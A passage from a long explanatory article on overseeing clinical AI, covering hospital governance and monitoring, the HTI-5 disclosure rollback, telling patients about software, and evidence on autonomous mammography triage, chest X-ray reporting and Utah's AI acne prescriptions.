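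Seven physicians at one university hospital can't represent the profession, and all seven did research, so they knew more about AI than most colleagues. Their account still suggests why an override button is not enough. Mrs Marsh's oncologist could always ignore the 30%, but to challenge it she would need to know which outline the program had used, how similar patients at her hospital had fared, and whom to tell if she thought the program was wrong.

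### What the hospital must do around the tool

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a partnership of health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance on using AI. Its seven elements include governance, monitoring and reporting of safety events, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations*. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI* reports that hospitals should ask vendors how they validated a product and whether they can validate it locally, and should name the people responsible for monitoring it. The JAMA commentary *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) lists steps such as regular bias audits, training for each role and confidential reports of AI incidents to independent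 bodies.

The Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary AI certification for hospitals. It doesn't certify individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. A certified hospital could therefore still be using a badly calibrated program. Each hospital decides the details.

**Local testing.** Kocak and Cuocolo recommend starting with shadow deployment, in which the program runs in the background and nobody acts on its output, followed by a small pilot and then full use. Twenty local cases may be enough to expose an outlining program that often fails, but they are too few to establish whether 30% of patients given a 30% chance of response actually respond. If the program gave 20 patients a 30% chance but their real chance were 15%, about 3 would respond instead of 6. Even if 30% were correct,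 3 or fewer would respond about one time in nine. With 100 patients, 15 responses instead of 30 would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

The shadow period matters especially for likelihoods, because once doctors stop offering a drug to patients with low scores, nobody can observe how many of them would have responded. Mrs Okafor's hospital could have found its program's error most easily before anyone acted on the scores.

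If a hospital adopts a cut-off, it should write down the ratio of benefit to harm that the cut-off implies, which is three to one for a cut-off of 25%. Doctors and patients can then see what they are being asked to accept, and the hospital can state when a doctor may depart from the cut-off.

The hospital should name who may correct an outline, who may disregard a likelihood and who settles disputes between them. It also needs someone who can switch the program off for everybody at any hour, because a committee that meets once a month can choose products but can't stop a faulty one quickly.

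A program's performance can drift, or decline, when patients, scanners or the flow of data change. Departments can watch for sudden shifts in the average likelihood or in how much staff edit the outlines. To interpret a fall in editing, they also need a regular sample of outlines drawn without the software. Kocak and Cuocolo report the European Society of Radiology's position that the software's provider is legally responsible for this surveillance, but that radiologists should oversee outputs, report incidents and give structured feedback.

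A hospital can stop using a program more easily if it has agreed beforehand on the conditions for stopping, such as a missed tumour of a kind the maker had claimed the program could detect, or a likelihood that is clearly wrong in 100 patients. Staff must also still be able to do the work by hand.

Training in AI is a weak point. In a 2026 American Medical Association survey, more than a quarter of physicians had received none and only 11% had received a lot, Knowable Magazine reports. Kottler wants training to cover specific failures, such as a program that is wrong on 30% of scans in which the patient moved.

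### The federal label that is about to disappear

Hospitals in the United States are losing one source of the information they need for these checks. Since January 2025, developers of federally certified health record software have had to give users standard information about any predictive tool they supply. This consists of 31 items for predictive tools and 13 for tools based on published evidence, according to *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) from ONC, the federal office that runs the certification. According to Nonalgorithmic, the 31 items included who paid for the tool, which patients it was for, what data it learned from and how well it performed.

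From 28 December 2026, a new rule, HTI-5, removes all these items, along with the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. It keeps the feedback requirements for evidence-based tools, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination already deal with the safety of algorithms.

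The first reason is probably true, but it doesn't account for the hospital staff who buy and monitor software. They needed the label most and, as some commenters on the proposal pointed out, were its main readers. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement. The appeal to the FDA is also weak, because many decision-support tools fall outside FDA review. For those tools, the FDA's advice on explaining the basis of a recommendation is not binding.

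The label covered only tools that the record's developer supplied, so it might not have covered a likelihood program that Mrs Marsh's hospital bought separately. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and ask for it again with every update. Large hospitals will find that easier than small ones. ONC may return to the subject in its next set of rules, which could be proposed before the end of 2026, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

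### What to tell the patient

Kottler says patients do not want AI systems to provide their care autonomously. This is a clinician's impression, and it does not show whether patients who want a doctor to decide also want to hear about the software. The Australian prostate study is better evidence of how patients use the information, because the men's choices broadly followed their level of risk.

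Verma and colleagues treat the patient's say in treatment planning as a form of contestability. One physician in their study said that "the patient is always part of the solution". A radiation oncologist said he could not tell a patient that he trusted a model unless he was sure it could choose the right treatment for that patient.

A reasonable rule is for doctors to tell patients about software whose output could change which treatments they are offered. Listing every program used on a scan would take up the appointment and obscure the important one. Mrs Marsh's oncologist could tell her that software estimated the 30% from her scan, what that figure does and does not predict, and how often such estimates have proved right for similar patients. The oncologist should also mention any treatment that would otherwise have been left out because of a low score. Texas already requires practitioners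 to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis, but a general notice at the reception desk would not give her any of this information.

### A protocol for Mrs Marsh

The hospital could reorganise Mrs Marsh's care using the sequence below, which combines the safeguards with the best evidence or the lowest cost. No trial has tested the sequence as a whole.

| Step | What the clinicians do | What the record keeps |
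|---|---|---|
| Reading the scan | The radiologist reads and measures before seeing the software's marks, then compares | Her 46 mm and the software's 52 mm, in order, with her reason: "collapsed lung included" |
| Checking the likelihood | A named oncologist confirms that the program suits this patient and used the corrected outline | Program version, outline used, the 30%, and results for similar local patients |
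| Tumour board | Members state the treatment they favour, then see the 30% | The preference before and after, the reasons and any dissent |
| Conversation | The oncologist explains the options and the 30%, and asks what matters to her | Treatments offered, what she heard about the software, her reasons and her choice |
| Planning outline | The radiation oncologist marks doubtful edges, opens the draft and checks every slice | The draft, the approved version, the changes and the time spent |
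| Second opinion | A colleague draws the doubtful stretch without seeing either line | Both lines, and who settled any difference |
| Follow-up | The team compares the result with the outputs | Tumour response, site of any recurrence, and any report to the maker |

It is easy to forget to check which outline the program used. If it calculated the 30% before the radiologist removed the collapsed lung from the outline, it measured the wrong tissue and somebody should run it again.

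A reviewer who opens this record a year later should look for judgements that the software could not have supplied, such as "collapsed lung included" rather than just "agree". Review time is useful evidence when it is very short, since nobody can check 20 structures in eight seconds, but a window that stayed open for ten minutes doesn't prove that anyone was looking at it. An unedited outline is not suspicious by itself, because the draft may have been good.

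Patterns across many patients are more informative. If the hospital has a 25% cut-off, the reviewer can compare patients just either side of it, such as those who score 24% and 26%. The two groups have almost the same chance of responding, so doctors who were using their judgement should offer the drugs to similar proportions of each. If they offered the drugs to 15% of the lower-scoring group and 85% of the higher-scoring group, they were mostly following the cut-off. The reviewer can also ask clinicians to check finished cases that contain known errors. This takes staff time, and people may look harder when they suspect a test, but it directly measures whether they can catch a mistake.

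Neither method can prove what happened in a single case. For Mrs Marsh, the most convincing evidence is that the plan changed after she talked to her oncologist, while the software's number stayed the same.

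## When may the AI act without a clinician?

The protocol for Mrs Marsh assumes that a clinician sees every output before it affects her. Regulators have begun to allow a few exceptions. In Europe, a company may now sell software that reports some mammograms as normal without a radiologist reading them, and in Utah, an AI program prescribes acne creams. Both handle some patients alone and pass the others to a clinician, which IMDRF calls conditional autonomy.

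### A trial of leaving low-risk mammograms unread

The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested whether a screening programme could safely let AI clear most mammograms alone. Elías-Cabot and colleagues reported it in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026). Between March 2022 and January 2024, the trial assessed 31,301 women's examinations using two strategies in parallel. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the AI strategy, the commercial program Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Examinations scoring 1 to 7 counted as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. OncoDaily's article of the same title gives the results.

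| | Two radiologists without AI | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that no radiologist read | 0 | 19,917 |
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The AI strategy found 15% more cancers with 64% fewer readings. It also recalled about 220 more women, roughly 190 of whom did not have cancer. The researchers aimed to show that recalls would rise by no more than 5% in relative terms, but they rose by 14.8%, so the trial failed on that measure.

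The two strategies together found 252 cancers. The AI strategy alone found 54 of them, and standard reading alone found 24. The software had labelled 11 of those 24 as low risk, so no radiologist would have looked at them under the AI strategy. The other 13 were in examinations that two radiologists read with AI support. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, compares 11 cancers missed with AI to 54 missed without it in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026). The fair comparison is 24 to 54, because the AI strategy missed all 24, and it still favours the AI strategy.

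However, all 54 extra cancers came from examinations that radiologists still read. Leaving the others unread saved 39,834 readings but missed 11 cancers, or about one for every 3,600 readings saved. Having radiologists read every examination with AI support might find most of the 11, but some programmes may not have enough radiologists to do so.

The risk also seemed to depend on the type of scan. Nine of the 11 missed cancers were in tomosynthesis examinations, which build a three-dimensional picture of the breast from X-rays at several angles. There was about one missed cancer per 1,000 tomosynthesis examinations labelled normal, compared with one per 5,400 ordinary mammograms. These numbers are too small to be sure of the difference, but Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the researchers called for more study of AI in tomosynthesis.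 *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 past tomosynthesis examinations, which estimated that a similar strategy could cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. In AITIC, the 11 missed cancers were 5.6% of those that standard reading found.

AITIC applied both strategies to the same women, so its results can't be due to one group having more cancer than the other. But the paired design also means the trial can't measure the main possible harm, which is delayed diagnosis. Standard reading caught the 11 cancers soon after the scan. Under the AI strategy alone, they would have stayed undiagnosed until the women had symptoms or came back for screening two years later. The trial also can't count cancers that both strategies missed. MASAI could compare interval cancers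 because it assigned women to separate groups, but at least one radiologist read every mammogram in that trial.

Some of the additional cancers may never have caused harm. The AI strategy found 35% more carcinomas in situ, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, but 10% more invasive cancers. ScreenPoint states that neither the FDA clearance nor the European certificate for its Transpara software covers autonomous use.

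### The first certificate for breast screening

In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced a European class IIb certificate for what it calls autonomous triage. Its software may report an examination as normal without a radiologist if it classes it as clearly normal. At least one radiologist must read all other examinations. Constantin (2026) explains in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that the certificate covers only organised population screening. A woman who sees her doctor about a lump would therefore still need a radiologist to read her images.

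Vara credits the certificate less to its AI model than to a monitoring system called ATMON, which tracks each site's mammography machines, the health of the software, and daily performance, including cancer detection and recall rates. If these move outside set limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists. In a post on its website, Vara compares the arrangement to an autopilot that alerts the pilots when they need to take over.

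Radiologists have to be available when that happens. Suppose the software clears 57% of examinations, as it would have in Vara's largest study, and two radiologists read each of the others. If ATMON switched the software off, radiologists would have 2.3 times as many readings to do (1 ÷ 0.43). A programme that had cut its staff to match the lower workload could not cope for long, so it would have to keep spare radiologists or accept a backlog.

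Missed cancers are also too rare and appear too late to set off the alarm quickly. In Vara's study, a typical site screened about 2,000 women a month. Radiologists found cancers among examinations the software had tagged as normal at a rate that would give a site of that size about one every five months. If the rate doubled, the site would miss four or five a year instead of two or three, and would learn of many only when the women developed symptoms. ATMON must therefore rely on indirect signs, such as a new machine or a change in how many examinations the software clears. It may catch a sudden fault this way, but a gradual decline in how well the software detects one kind of cancer would be harder to see.

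Vara also says that ATMON provides the human oversight that the EU's AI Act will require, but this is the company's interpretation of the law. An automatic return to human reading could help meet the requirement for a safe way to stop the system. However, Article 14 concerns what people must be able to do, and the screening programme would still have to assign competent people to monitor the system. In Britain, a more basic obstacle is that the radiation regulations require a trained person to evaluate every mammogram.

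Vara concedes that screening programmes will not adopt autonomous triage "tomorrow" and says any rollout will follow national guidelines.

### What the PRAIM study tested

Vara describes its PRAIM study as an important part of the evidence for the certificate. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared two groups of women screened at 12 German sites. At least one radiologist used Vara's software to read the mammograms of 260,739 women, and radiologists read the mammograms of the other 201,079 without it. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%. The recall rate was about the same in both groups.

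PRAIM was observational. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software, and some preferred it for examinations already tagged normal, then switched to another program for the harder ones. As a result, the AI group had fewer cancers, and the researchers had to change their analysis plan and reweight the data. Before this adjustment, detection was only about 8% higher with the software. The adjustment is reasonable and held up in several checks, but a randomised trial would not have needed it. Several of the paper's authors worked for Vara, including Stefan Bunk, its co-founder and chief technology officer.

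As Constantin points out, PRAIM also tested a different arrangement from the one in the certificate. Radiologists could see when the software had tagged an examination normal, but they still read it. The software's "safety net" raised an alert only after a radiologist had cleared an examination that the software had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The safety net is a good example of AI and a radiologist working together, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the radiologist is absent.

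The only evidence from PRAIM on autonomy is a calculation Eisemann and colleagues made afterwards of what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. This is encouraging, but the researchers call the scenario fictitious.

### Normal chest X-rays

Vara's certificate was the first of its kind for breast screening, but Europe had an earlier precedent for chest X-rays. Oxipit's ChestLink received its European mark in March 2022, according to AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*. It reports X-rays without involving a radiologist when they show no abnormality, as Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* describes. It is also in class IIb.

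AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI* reports the company's claim that ChestLink had processed more than 500,000 X-rays in pilots with 99% sensitivity and no clinically relevant errors. These figures come from the vendor, and the absence of errors also depends on how thoroughly anyone checked, since a patient whose X-ray is reported as normal may go home and have the disease diagnosed elsewhere.

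### Reports that AI drafts and a radiologist signs

Other companies are working on the step before autonomy, in which AI writes a draft of the whole report and a radiologist edits and signs it. The FDA gave "breakthrough" designations to at least three such projects or their close relatives in 2026:

| Company and product | Month | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic Clinical Technologies, Cognita CXR | March | Helps radiologists to interpret chest X-rays, using a model that generates text |
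| Aidoc, First Read | June | Drafts report text for chest X-rays |
| Harrison.ai, draft reporting | November | Drafts reports from the image, earlier scans and the patient's history |

An FDA breakthrough designation does not authorise a device for sale, and only 16% of designated devices have received that permission, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). Harrison.ai's and Aidoc's drafting products are still investigational. Aidoc's designation covers only four life-threatening findings, although its product, First Read, analyses chest X-rays more broadly (Aidoc, 2026). Mosaic Clinical Technologies (2026) likewise describes its designation as covering several critical conditions. Europe has moved faster, with a2z Radiology AI announcing in November 2026 a European certificate for software that detects 182 kinds of finding on CT scans and supplies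 content for a draft report.

All of these companies say the radiologist stays in charge. But she has more to check in a draft report than in a mark on a scan. If the draft describes the liver as normal, she has to look at the liver to check, and it is tempting to correct only the sentences that look odd. Aidoc acknowledges that automation bias is a known risk of such drafts.

Harrison.ai reports that its drafts cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study. It also reports that, for 14 important kinds of finding, the drafts included 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. That would be a large benefit if radiologists noticed and accepted the additions. But a radiologist would have to find the other 37% in about half the time, while working from a fluent draft that does not mention them. Hospitals most need to know how many abnormalities radiologists missed because the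 draft had left them out, and the company's figures do not show this.

In its August discussion paper, the FDA suggested it might assess this kind of AI somewhat as medicine assesses doctors. Before reaching patients, a product would need to pass non-clinical benchmark tests and a clinical check that it works as intended. Doctors in training also earn independence gradually, and Utah has applied a similar idea to prescribing.

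### Utah's AI prescriptions

On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which AI issues new prescriptions for acne. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a patient scans her face with an app and fills in her medical history. The software scores the acne from clear to severe, picks a treatment based on the score and her health details, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy.

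A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 400, the AI prescribes without prior approval and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks only a sample, each week according to KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*, or at least 10% once a month according to HealthDay. Once prior approval ends, a patient may have used the cream for days before anyone looks at her case.

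A program makes a full treatment decision when it judges whether a drug's benefit is worth its side effects, chooses the drug, and starts the treatment. A program that only outlines a tumour or estimates a treatment likelihood leaves those steps to the person who uses its output.

The risk is low mainly because the program can choose from only eight creams and gels. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that the pilot is for adults with mild to moderate acne and excludes oral drugs, including the powerful acne medicine isotretinoin. The pilot also excludes patients who are pregnant or have a weakened immune system. The usual side effects of the creams are redness, dryness and peeling, which stop when the patient stops using the cream.

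If clearing someone's acne is worth ten times the nuisance of a cream that does not work, then by the threshold formula, treatment is worthwhile at any chance of benefit above 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or 9%. If it is worth five times the nuisance, the threshold is 17%. Most suitable patients probably have a better chance than either figure, so the program can prescribe without knowing much about what each one values. Physicians made the harder choices when they approved the list.

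The list does not protect against every mistake. The program could treat a rash that only looks like acne, or miss a pregnancy the patient did not mention. Nolla says its system agreed with doctors in more than 96% of internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. Checking a sample of prescriptions will not reliably reveal rare errors. If one prescription in 200 were unsafe and a physician checked 100 of the 1,000 issued in a month, the chance of finding none of the unsafe ones would be about 61% (0.995^100). Nolla must also report adverse events to the state within 24 hours, which may reveal more errors if patients complain.

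Utah set aside its own law on who may prescribe, but it cannot waive federal device law, and the FDA generally counts software that analyses photographs for a medical purpose as a device. The Utah Department of Commerce says that such agreements do not mean the state endorses or approves the technology. Each prescription will carry a clinician's name, although no clinician writes it. If that clinician has not seen the case, the patient can learn little from the name about who decided, and the clinician could end up in Elish's "moral crumple zone", blamed for a decision they did not control.

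An earlier Utah pilot shows how much it can matter to consult the medical licensing board beforehand. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions that doctors have already written. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician checks the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and then about 10% at random. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) records that 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter of concern in April 2026. HealthDay reports that the board protested that it had not been consulted and warned of risks to residents. The state kept the pilot but removed two drugs. Nolla met the board before starting, and a physician the board chose will oversee the reviews.

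How much harm a drug can do is a better guide to the risk than whether the prescription is new. Renewing a drug seems like a smaller step than starting one because a doctor has already decided that the patient should have it. But the patient's health may have changed since the last prescription, and some renewed drugs are much more dangerous than an acne cream.

### Whether to remove a human who adds errors

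The head of New York City's public hospitals has spoken of replacing radiologists with AI, and radiology societies have objected. A serious argument for removing people from some decisions is that if software is more accurate alone than with a person who sometimes wrongly overrules it, that person's involvement harms patients, even if it is reassuring. Pranav Rajpurkar's proposal to divide cases between AI and radiologists is based partly on this argument.

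PRAIM offers a way to test the argument on examinations that the software tagged normal:

| Examinations tagged normal by the software | Read with the AI viewer | Read without it |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled | 1,905 | 1,162 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 examinations | 1.3 | 2.3 |

In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,885 women without cancer to find 20 with it, or about 94 for each cancer. The adjusted figure for the whole control group was about 6. Examinations tagged normal took a radiologist 39 seconds on average, so even one reader would spend about 84 hours per cancer found. That time might save more lives if spent on suspicious mammograms or on scans of patients who are already ill. On these figures, a programme could reasonably decide that reading examinations tagged normal is not worth it.

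The right-hand column weakens the case, because radiologists who did not use the AI viewer found cancers in these examinations at nearly twice the rate. The radiologists chose which viewer to use and the numbers are small, so the difference may be due to selection or chance. But the word "normal" may also have made those using the AI viewer look less carefully, as the missing marks seemed to do in Taib's experiment. Part of the evidence that radiologists add little may therefore come from showing them the AI's answer first. Before removing them, a programme could hide the tag and see whether they find more cancers.

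Radiologists who read every case also check the software as a whole. If an update makes the software miss a type of tumour, radiologists who still see those tumours may notice within weeks. Without them, the screening programme has to wait for interval cancers to appear. It could keep some of this protection by having radiologists read a random sample of the cleared examinations without knowing which ones the software had cleared. The sample would have to be large, because only about 2 in 10,000 cleared examinations would be expected to contain a cancer.

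According to HealthDay, Dr John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told the Los Angeles Times that AI practising medicine alone should meet very high standards, as humans must, and that he did not think it could. AITIC gives reason to doubt that he is right about every task. The two radiologists without AI missed 54 cancers that the AI strategy found, yet nobody proposes to ban double reading. It would be fairer to judge both arrangements by how many patients they harm.

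The argument for removing the clinician works only where someone can establish what the error was. A biopsy can show that a radiologist was wrong to clear a mammogram, but no test could show that Mrs Marsh or her oncologist was wrong when she chose radiotherapy after her board had favoured drugs and surgery. A study that scored every departure from the software's recommendation as an error would count her choice as a human error.

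### How far this is from choosing a cancer treatment

| What the AI does alone | When a person takes over | What a mistake may do |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a normal chest X-ray | The X-ray may be abnormal | Leave a disease undiagnosed |
| Reports a clearly normal screening mammogram | Any other result | Let a cancer grow until symptoms or the next screening |
| Renews a prescription | The renewal does not look appropriate | Continue a drug that a doctor would have stopped |
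| Prescribes an acne cream | Severe acne, a safety exclusion or low confidence | Irritate the skin or delay the right treatment |

In each of these cases, the AI answers one narrow question about patients who are mostly alike, and it may give only the answer that usually carries little risk. For example, it may clear a mammogram but not diagnose cancer and send the woman to surgery. When it is unsure, it can pass the decision to a person. The patient's preferences seldom change the answer, because few patients want more tests after a normal result.

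If screening software clears a patient who has cancer, the mistake can be fatal. Autonomy in screening is defensible because such mistakes are rare and radiologists miss cancers too. The case for Nolla's pilot is instead that its mistakes should do little harm, though they may be fairly common.

Mrs Marsh's choice between surgery and radiotherapy fits neither pattern. Both treatments can cause serious harm, nobody can undo an operation, and the software has no safe default to give while it passes difficult cases to a doctor. Feedback is also poor, because her doctors will never learn how she would have fared with the other treatment. More accurate software would improve the 30% estimate but could not supply her decision threshold.

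Some outlines are more realistic candidates for use without a clinician's review. Experts agree almost perfectly on where the lungs end, and edited software outlines of the hip bones are generally at least as good as hand-drawn ones. A department might one day let software finalise these outlines so that clinicians can spend the time saved on the tumour's edge. It would first need evidence that the unreviewed outlines did not change the dose in a way that mattered. NICE's current conditions would not allow this, because they require a trained professional to review every outline.
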